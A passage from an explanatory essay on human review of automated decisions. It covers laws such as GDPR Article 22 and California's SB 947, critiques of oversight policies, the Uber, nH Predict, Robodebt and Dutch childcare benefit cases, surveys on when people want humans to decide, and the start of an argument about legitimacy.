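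Corroboration can be minimal, though, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. A manager could confirm that the scanner was idle by checking its log. The manager would learn whether the software had confused two workers, but not that this worker had been helping an injured colleague. The reviewer may interview witnesses or read personnel files but doesn't have to. The statute sets no minimum time or training for the review, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

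The bill also became weaker as it went through the legislature. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version gave workers a copy of the last 12 months of data the system had used, and another let them sue for damages. In the final version, workers get only a description of their data, and only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce its rules.

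| Rule | When it applies | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after *SCHUFA* | Nobody had a meaningful part in a significant decision, or someone drew strongly on an automated score | Consider the case, with the power to change the result |
| UK Act of 2025 | Nobody had a meaningful part in a significant decision | Usually, intervene if the person asks |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An organisation uses a high-risk AI system | Be able to understand, disregard and stop the system |
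| *State v. Loomis* | A Wisconsin judge sees a risk score at sentencing | Give independent reasons for the sentence |
| California's SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone | Corroborate the output |

An official who can only approve a tool's figure would probably fail Article 22's test of whether a human decided, but a similar reviewer in a Californian company might satisfy SB 947 by checking the figure against the tool's own data. The Californian worker has a right to know that someone checked the figure, but not a right to have a person make the decision.

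### Could these rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these can do harm even when organisations follow them. In The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms, he examined 41 policies and argued that they share a mistaken assumption:

1. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors.
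2. Research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
3. Officials can nevertheless point to the human reviewer as a reason to trust the algorithm, so agencies adopt flawed systems that they might otherwise have had to fix or reject.
4. When a system harms someone, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of on the managers and vendors who chose and built it.

*Loomis* is a good example of the third step. The court listed several reasons to doubt COMPAS but allowed judges to use it, partly because they would read the list. But a judge can't tell from a warning that some scores may be wrong whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. The warnings may have done more to make the tool acceptable than to protect defendants.

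The second step is less secure than Green's conclusion requires. Staff at the child-maltreatment hotline did follow the tool less often when it displayed a wrong score, and about a tenth of the bail judges outperformed their tool. The third step is a claim about what agencies would do without oversight rules. Some might refuse to buy a bad tool, but others might buy it anyway and use it without a reviewer. Green's proposal is meant to prevent that by making an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public could then approve or reject it.

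The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that oversight can become a symbolic gesture, and that an organisation shouldn't use a human reviewer to excuse a defective system. But the EDPS thinks that organisations can make oversight work better. It adopts four necessary conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues:

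1. The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
2. The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate its output.
3. The reviewer has agency, so that they can really override the system when appropriate.
4. The reviewer has "fitting intentions", such as wanting the decision to be fair.

The first and third conditions are easy to confuse. A screen may have an override button that staff dare not press, because they fear the consequences of rejecting an answer that turns out to be right or feel unqualified to challenge it. So the EDPS holds managers, as well as individual reviewers, responsible for meeting the conditions. It also wants organisations to presume "automation by default" wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations, which means treating the tool as if it were deciding alone and arranging oversight accordingly. This presumption would usefully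 complement *SCHUFA*, because an agency would have to plan, before any court ruling, for the possibility that its advice settles decisions.

Good intentions are probably the hardest of the four to secure. The EDPS describes a study in which the European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A reviewer who shares the employer's priorities may approve an unfair decision even after reading the whole file.

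More information doesn't always help either. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, those who saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation chose less accurately, apparently because the explanation made the mistake more convincing.

These conditions address Green's complaint about reviewers who are set up to fail. They only partly address his doubt about human judgement, because they are necessary but not sufficient. A careful, independent and well-informed official could still reverse more right answers than wrong ones, as in Huq's argument. An agency would have to measure separately whether its officials do this.

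### Signs of real review

Nobody can observe directly whether an official made a decision her own. An auditor, a court or a claimant's lawyer can look for evidence that she was in a position to do so:

- The reviewer has the authority to change the result herself, without a supervisor's consent.
- She sees the original evidence as well as the score, including the specialist's letter that the tool ignored, and she can hear from the person affected.
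- She has enough time for the files she receives. An official with 80 files and an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, whatever the agency's policy promises.
- She is competent to decide such cases without the tool, and still does so often enough to stay in practice.
- Her incentives don't favour agreement. Overriding the tool takes about as much paperwork as accepting it, and managers don't count overrides against her.
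- The agency keeps a record of overrides, with the reasons for them and what happened on appeal.

The last of these gives outsiders the most evidence, but the number of overrides means little without an estimate of the tool's errors. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 claims and a separate check of a random sample suggests that about 100 are wrong. If officials changed five of the 1,000 results, they corrected at most about 5% of the errors. If the tool had made only about five errors, the same five overrides could have come from excellent officials who corrected the errors or careless ones who changed five correct results. The agency would have to re-examine the cases to find out which.

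## Cases in which human review was missing or nominal

Organisations rarely publish records of how often their staff override a machine. Most of what outsiders know about failed review comes from regulators, courts and public inquiries that acted after people complained. Two of the cases below involve companies and two involve governments. The software ranged from a calculation that divided one number by another to a self-learning model.

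### Uber's automatic deactivations

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers in Europe for low customer ratings and for signs of fraud, such as needless detours. It automatically suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, persistently low ratings could also lead to permanent removal. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed.

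In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person should have considered each case before the decision, but the regulator found that nobody had. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority, CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". French drivers had brought the original complaint in 2020 through a human rights group, and the Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

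Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters, whose report CNA carried, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. The regulator has given no count of its own, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, and it based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover.

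According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, and that its current policies include human review. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fine wouldn't compensate the drivers, so a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action for them.

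In an earlier case, several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it permanently removed them for alleged fraud. Uber said a risk team in Cracow had investigated every case by hand. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court Chambers' translation), and overturned a lower court ruling that had accepted the reviews. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the court had seen no example of the team speaking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the removal permanent.

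The court was judging Uber's evidence, so the Cracow team may have done careful work that Uber documented badly, but the drivers had no way to find out. The court ordered Uber to explain its decisions, and Uber later had to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to do so for two drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

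### nH Predict and the length of a nursing home stay

Many older Americans get their public health insurance through private companies, under a program called Medicare Advantage. After leaving the hospital, some need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. The insurer UnitedHealth has a subsidiary, naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict compares a patient with earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last.

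UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the intended division of work. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

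Employees gave a different account to Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT. *Denied by AI*, their summary for the Online Journalism Awards, says staff had an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected and could be fired for missing it. For an average stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Because the target was an overall one, a patient could stay longer, but only if others left earlier.

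Both accounts could be largely true. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, but choose the date themselves. A coordinator with a target to meet has good reason to schedule that review close to the predicted discharge date and then pass the case to a physician. Even if the physician judges the case fairly, patients who are reviewed early and often have more chances to be refused.

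In at least one case, a physician also saw the estimate. Ross and Herman obtained the records of a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. Two days before her payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days and asserted that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. This was a different insurer, and a physician can cite a number without relying on it, but the record suggests that the tool and the decision were not strictly separate.

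The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, his coverage ended after about 19 days and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it rejects most of the suit's allegations.

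The courts have given patients no remedy so far. *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025) reported that a judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The rest of the case is a contract dispute about whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. The case could therefore end without a finding on whether Lokken still needed care.

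The lawsuit may still show whether the 1% target worked as the employees described. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and on whether it had designed the tool to replace physicians' judgement, but did not require it to produce the source code. As of September 2026, the court had not certified a class, and the plaintiffs had until 14 October to name their experts. In 2024, the federal Medicare agency told insurers that they may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage on the prediction alone.

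### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and correctly reports no earnings for the 13 fortnights he spends on benefits. The software spreads his annual income of A$13,000 evenly across the year, which puts A$500 in each of those fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplified rate), it calculates a debt of 13 × A$250 = A$3,250, although he owes nothing.

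Under the older procedure, an official who noticed a mismatch investigated it and could demand payroll records from the employer. Robodebt passed that work to the recipient, who had to explain the mismatch online, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. The first letters didn't give the number of the helpline that dealt with these cases. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the software used average income to calculate a debt, and in the scheme's fully online version usually no official checked it. This reversed the burden of proof, since the law required the government to prove that somebody owed it money.

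When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

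The commission also found that government lawyers had warned against averaging before the scheme started. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The department didn't challenge his rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the department could cancel one person's debt and keep using the same method against everyone else. The public lost power as well as the recipients, because voters had no way of finding out that the practice was illegal and so couldn't object to it.

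The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that one such debt was invalid. It later refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. It paid A$112 million in compensation under the first settlement and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Few people now defend the method, but people still disagree about who was to blame. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, rejects the commission's finding that he allowed cabinet to be misled.

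### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether they had qualified. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of being wrong, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

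Officials were supposed to examine each selected file and decide whether the parent was entitled to the money. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model gave them no reason for a high score, so they didn't know what they were looking for. They also had to demand the whole year's benefit back if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. Officials could also refuse an instalment plan to parents they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

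Tens of thousands of families ended up in debt, and some lost their homes. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data.

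How far the law required this severity is disputed. The tax authority believed it had no choice, and for years the country's highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the authority could reduce a demand in proportion to the mistake. Parliament had not rewritten the statute in between, so a good part of the harm came from how officials and judges read it.

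The model's share of the harm is also uncertain. Some of the worst-treated families came under suspicion because officials, rather than the model, chose to investigate their childminding agency for fraud and stopped payments to its customers as a group. The parliamentary committee concentrated on such group investigations and did not report how many families the model had selected.

### Harm from the software and harm from the policy

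One way to separate the two is to imagine clerks applying the same rule by hand. In the Dutch case, they would have done most of the same damage, because the all-or-nothing rule determined the size of each debt. Random selection would have changed which families were ruined and put less of the burden on foreigners. If the rule had been proportionate, the biased model would still have singled people out unfairly, but the mother in the example would have owed about €200.

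Officials had sometimes averaged people's income before Robodebt, and could have made the same mistake without automation. But they had carried out about 20,000 reviews a year, while the automated scheme at its height started roughly that many in a week. As a result, an unlawful method that might have wronged some thousands of people reached hundreds of thousands. Automation also removed the official who might have telephoned an employer to check.

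Software could also have fixed the error. Australian employers now report wages every payday, and a program with those figures would not have needed averages. That fits Huq's preference for better machines over human reviewers, though such a program wouldn't have helped anyone whose employer reported the wrong wage.

For nH Predict, how managers used the estimate is probably the more important question. Even without software, an insurer can press its staff to shorten stays by giving them an average to aim for. A prediction for each patient makes the pressure more precise and perhaps easier to defend on medical grounds. The court's order cites a 2024 Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But the contractor's staff and procedures arrived with the tool, so the increase doesn't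 show how much the tool contributed. The higher rate also doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong.

If a person had applied Uber's policy on low ratings, many of the same drivers would presumably still have lost their accounts. But a reviewer with time and authority might have noticed that a detour avoided roadworks, or that one group of passengers had marked a driver down unfairly. Uber has a reasonable interest in stopping fraud quickly, since waiting for a reviewer costs money while a dishonest driver keeps working. That justifies a suspension of a few hours better than it justifies permanent removal.

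### Where the human check failed

| Case | Who checked the result | What favoured the machine's result | What the affected person could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's automatic deactivations | Nobody, according to the regulator | Deactivation took effect without anyone's approval | Complain after losing the income |
| Uber's fraud removals (2023 ruling) | A risk team, whose work Uber couldn't show to be more than symbolic | The court found no evidence of conversations with drivers | Sue for an explanation |
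| nH Predict | Coordinators, then physicians | A reported target tied to the estimate | Appeal while paying for care or going without |
| Robodebt | Usually nobody | A missing reply or payslip led to a debt | Find old payslips or go to a tribunal |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials | A high score with no reasons, and an all-or-nothing rule | Go to courts that upheld the rule until 2019 |

Adding a reviewer is an obvious remedy where there was none, as with Uber's automatic suspensions. It would have helped much less in the Netherlands, where officials handled the files but believed the law left them no discretion. At naviHealth, if the employees' account is right, more reviewers with the same target would have had the same reason to agree with the algorithm. Managers would have had to drop the target, or at least stop threatening people who missed it.

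The chance to object mattered in all of these cases, but its usefulness depended on what an appeal cost and what happened before it was decided. A nursing home patient who appeals has to pay to stay or go home before she is ready. A driver may have rent due before getting an answer. Robodebt's recipients could go to a tribunal, and some won, but each win helped only the person who had brought the case. An appeal corrects a faulty system only if someone with authority over it has to act on the result.

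### What scandals can't measure

We can't use these four cases to estimate how often automated decisions harm people, or whether they do so more often than decisions by officials, because the cases became known only after something went badly wrong. Other harm can go unreported, since people who don't know they have a right are unlikely to complain when it is ignored. According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

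Many reports give nH Predict a "90% error rate". As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, the figure is the lawsuit's estimate of the share of *appealed* denials that insurers reversed, and the lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about two reversals, which doesn't show how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

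A federal inspection with better data also leaves the share of wrong refusals uncertain. PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026) summarises the inspection's findings on 19 insurance groups in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered. So of every 100 refusals, the insurers reversed about 17 and upheld one on appeal, while 82 went unchallenged. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong refusals could be between 17% and 99%. It might be below 17%, because some appeals succeed on evidence that the insurer hadn't seen the first time.

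These figures about the insurers are alarming, but they aren't evidence about nH Predict. They cover requests for admission, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for those requests in May 2023.

To find a real error rate, an investigator would have to draw a random sample of all decisions, including approvals and unappealed refusals, and have independent experts decide those cases again without seeing the first result. Doing the same for decisions that officials made without software would show which process made more mistakes. Neither the Uber decision nor the nH Predict filings contain such a comparison.

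## What the public and professionals want humans to decide

Even a perfect audit would measure only how often an agency's software is wrong, and people may object to being judged by software no matter how accurate it is. In surveys of the public and professionals, most respondents want a human to make the final decision when a lot is at stake, but there is much less evidence about what they expect that human to do.

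### Using AI and being judged by it

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The researchers asked about decisions on hiring, lending, college admissions, parole and who gets a medical procedure first. For each decision, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide unsupervised. More would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole, but 45% to 54% would keep it out altogether. The sample wasn't random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.

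In the same survey, 72% of respondents had tried at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, based on a survey of 2,500 US adults in March 2026, found that people were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses or handling their finances.

The harm a mistake could do doesn't fully explain which decisions people want humans to make. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, of whom 60% would be uncomfortable and 30% comfortable if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. Of the healthcare tasks listed, people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a refused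 claim, but an insurer saves money by refusing claims, and patients may suspect that its software favors the insurer.

### If the machine is more accurate

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,397 US adults. Pollsters asked what people would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% chose both together.

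This may not mean that people are willing to give up accuracy to keep a human involved. Many respondents probably assumed that two readers would catch more than one, whereas in the pooled experiments people using AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Respondents also weren't told who would prevail if the human and the AI disagreed. A pollster could test what people would give up by telling them that adding the human means two more missed cancers per 1,000 patients, and then asking again.

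An experiment with job seekers comes closer to testing this. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), participants chose between hiring processes whose features varied, which let the researchers estimate each feature's effect. Participants were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human made the decision after AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. A right to appeal, a way to opt out and a bias audit each made a process more appealing too, but by less.

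Job seekers valued those three features about as much when the AI made more mistakes. If they wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued them more when errors were common, so this supports the view that people care about fair procedure for its own sake. But the researchers couldn't show that this was also true of human involvement, the feature job seekers valued most.

Job seekers also made little distinction between kinds of human involvement, even though an applicant whom the software screens out may never reach the human. A human decision after AI screening raised the chance that they would choose a process by 25.7 percentage points, only three fewer than a human decision after AI suggestions.

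People also have preferences about how a machine reasons. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans recruited online to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI. One reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person, one gave accurate explanations but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one couldn't explain how it reached its answers. A majority chose human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 uses, including bail or parole, scarce medical treatment and advice on moral dilemmas. For troubleshooting software and flagging card fraud, people tended to prefer the unfamiliar reasoning.

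The descriptions probably influenced the answers, since "thoughtful" is more appealing than "foreign", a word the researchers used for the second kind. Participants also could not choose a human decision-maker, so the results show which machine they would prefer but not whether they want one. Still, the results suggest that some people who object to AI in court do so partly because of how they expect it to reason.

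### Letting AI act and letting it decide

Professionals face a different choice, because they are deciding how much of their own work to hand over. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. Three AI models sorted 1,535 written responses from 448 developers by the most autonomy each would accept:

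1. AI has no part in the task.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only if the developer approves.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

Two researchers checked a sample of the ratings and largely agreed with them. The median response was level 3, while 10% of responses accepted level 4 and 16% accepted level 5.

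Developers let AI *act* when they move from level 2 to level 3, and let it *decide* when they move from level 3 to level 4. The second move is like changing our claimant's award from one that needs the official's approval to one that goes out unless the official stops it. Choudhuri and colleagues looked for what predicted each move. In the table, a figure below 1 means that developers who scored higher on a feature were less likely to make the move, and the brackets show the plausible range.

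| Feature | Letting AI act | Letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling accountable for the task | 0.82 (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identifying with the task | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| Finding the task demanding | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | 1.20 (1.05–1.42) |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 (1.00–1.61) | 1.29 (1.01–1.65) |
| Tolerance of risk | 1.40 (1.00–1.96) | 1.46 (1.03–2.07) |

The figures are odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation. A developer with a 26% chance of letting AI decide would have about a 22% chance if she identified with the task one standard deviation more strongly, and about a 30% chance if she found the task more demanding by the same amount.

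Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One said "marking my approval puts my name on it". Those who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less willing to give up the final judgement. Developers kept the most control over mentoring, communication and design, and gave up more in testing and security checks.

Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that different concerns govern the two boundaries, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Accountability has a statistically clear effect only on letting AI act, and identity only on letting it decide, yet the plausible ranges for each effect overlap heavily across the two columns. Demand is the factor whose effect is most likely to differ between the two boundaries. All the predictors together, including the type of task, explained only about 7% of the variation in how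 much autonomy developers accepted, while lasting differences between individuals explained far more. The respondents also came from one company that promotes AI, and most of the 8,000 developers invited didn't reply.

If the effect of demand holds in other jobs, overworked benefits officials would be the most tempted to let software decide. That is worrying for claimants, who have no say over an official's workload. Developers, by contrast, can often test code and undo a mistake before it hurts anyone.

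### Doctors and their authority

In *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025) reviewed research published before November 2023 and found only seven qualitative studies on the subject. In five, participants worried that AI would reduce doctors' control over clinical decisions. In four, they thought it could strengthen that control, especially for less experienced doctors, by confirming their judgement or suggesting options they hadn't considered. Participants in three studies agreed that doctors should keep final authority. Only one study deliberately recruited people who had used medical AI, and the others showed participants descriptions or videos of it.

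In newer interviews and focus groups, *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* found that doctors accepted AI for standardised decisions. Several feared that hospitals would come to treat AI output as the norm, leaving doctors less room to depart from it.

Chinese doctors were more welcoming. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 2,708 doctors in 14 provinces, collected between May and September 2025. About 78% expected to be ready within five years to use AI that prescribes drugs, and 74% thought it suitable where standard treatment guidelines exist. But when they had to choose between an AI model's clinical effectiveness and their own autonomy, 66% put their autonomy first.

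Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that doctors prefer AI whose prescriptions remain subject to a doctor's discretion. That may well be good for patients if doctors use their discretion to catch mistakes. But the question set autonomy against effectiveness, and patients would be worse off with a less effective prescription. So although a doctor's wish to keep a decision is good evidence of what the doctor would lose, it is only weak evidence of what is best for the patient.

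### When people accept or choose the machine

Patients sometimes agree to let AI decide. Zhang and colleagues describe their earlier trial of a model that prescribed a drug to prevent a severe complication of blood stem-cell transplants. Most doctors and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe, and they mostly followed its prescriptions. Because the model was there to assist transplant specialists, this shows that people accepted the AI, not that they preferred it to a specialist.

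Some people choose a machine over a person when they expect the person to be biased. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (2023), Florian Pethig and Julia Kroenung let unemployed women choose whether an algorithm or a person would evaluate their job prospects. The women were more likely to choose the algorithm over a man than over a woman. Surveys about "a human" in general miss this, because respondents may picture a fair one.

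People can also want to hand over a decision that is theirs to make. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined helping a hospital committee decide who should get a kidney. One participant wanted to follow a computer that had been programmed fairly, to avoid feeling guilty about the result. Susienka would count that relief as a loss, because nobody would bear the moral weight of the decision.

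Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful, but 17 urged caution and significant human oversight. The researchers write that most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, although they identify only six who said so. Some feared that AI would lack empathy, while others hoped it would be free of human bias. During the interview, four participants changed their minds on which facts about a patient should count, and six were unsure of their judgements. A poll that allows a few seconds per question would record first answers like these as settled opinions.

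### Does experience make people more willing?

People who use AI more are often more willing to give it authority. Developers with more AI experience were more willing to let it decide, and the Chinese doctors who used medical AI heavily had about three times the odds of being in the more optimistic of two groups. In Germany, *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* (Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2023 answers from 497 volunteers about AI that would advise emergency doctors working remotely. Those who used chatbots more often were more accepting. The researchers had told participants that the doctor would still make every decision, and participants insisted on this in their written answers.

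Experience may build trust, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it. People who are more familiar with AI are not always more comfortable with it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) to the healthcare survey shows that adults under 30 were the age group least comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment, with 68% uncomfortable, compared with 57% of people aged 65 or over.

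### What people say and what they do

SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* reports on a poll of 1,007 US adults in January 2026. It found that 42% were open to AI being part of their healthcare, down from 52% in 2024, yet half of those who use AI said they relied on it for important health decisions. These answers are compatible because someone who asks a chatbot about a lump chooses when to ask and whether to believe the answer, but has much less control over what a hospital's software does with their file. Some people may also turn to a chatbot because they can't get an appointment.

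Both figures come from polls, and people's behaviour can differ from their answers in either direction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study in which people who saw an algorithm's advice about defendants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases, though in many of the others they may already have agreed with it. But planted wrong suggestions usually misled inexperienced radiologists, who were free to reject them. Chatbot users also tended to approve of conversations that might disempower them. A professional who wants to keep the final decision may therefore still defer to the machine.

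### How much weight preferences deserve

Preferences matter partly because they show whether people consent. A patient who wants a doctor to read her scan has a strong claim to one because it is her body, even if she is wrong to think a doctor would read it better. Preferences also matter because institutions need trust. If people avoid a clinic because they distrust its software, the software can't help them, however accurate it is.

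But many people have opinions about AI without knowing much about it. When the Rutgers researchers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, about what people would get by guessing on true-or-false questions. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The change of party in the presidency during that time may explain these shifts better than anything people had learned about AI. Support for strict regulation differed less by party, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

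The views of the people a decision affects most can also differ from the average. In the Pew survey, 43% of upper-income adults were comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. If the same gap exists for welfare software, a national majority could approve of a system that most claimants oppose.

Even informed and unanimous approval wouldn't prove that the boundary between human and automated decisions was in the right place. Robodebt would still have charged people money they didn't owe if every voter had supported it. And if radiologists' overrides caused more cancers to go undetected, the popularity of human review wouldn't help the patients whose cancers were missed.

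The surveys also don't show what would satisfy people who want a human to make the final decision. Under the new NDIS model, an official approves a budget but can't change the amount. This might count as human review in a pollster's question, but few respondents are likely to have had such an official in mind. Pollsters would learn more by describing what the reviewer can change, how long they spend on each case and how often they depart from the machine's decision, and then asking whether people would still accept the result.

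## Who should have the authority to draw the line

People who tell pollsters that a human should make the final decision rarely get to choose what that human may do. A minister decides this by signing a regulation, a manager by setting a target, or a company by training a model. Whether any of them has the right to decide it is a question of *legitimacy*, which public decision-making must have before it can rightfully impose its results on people.

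Having the right to make a decision is different from making it well. A contractor can choose a sensible threshold when only parliament had the right to choose it, even if parliament would have chosen a worse one. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without drawing on political philosophers' work on it.

### Danaher's argument from opacity

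Some philosophers think that good results make a procedure legitimate, while others look to the procedure itself, such as whether the people it affects can understand it and contribute. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), counts both. A court that mistreated witnesses to get more accurate verdicts would fail on procedure, and one that listened respectfully to everybody and then decided badly would fail on results. His argument about algorithms concerns procedure:

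1. Legitimate public decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher expects people to adopt software because it is faster and more accurate, replace it with something more complex, and end up deferring to a system that nobody can follow, without machines ever seizing power. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know the company does this because it is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software's directions.

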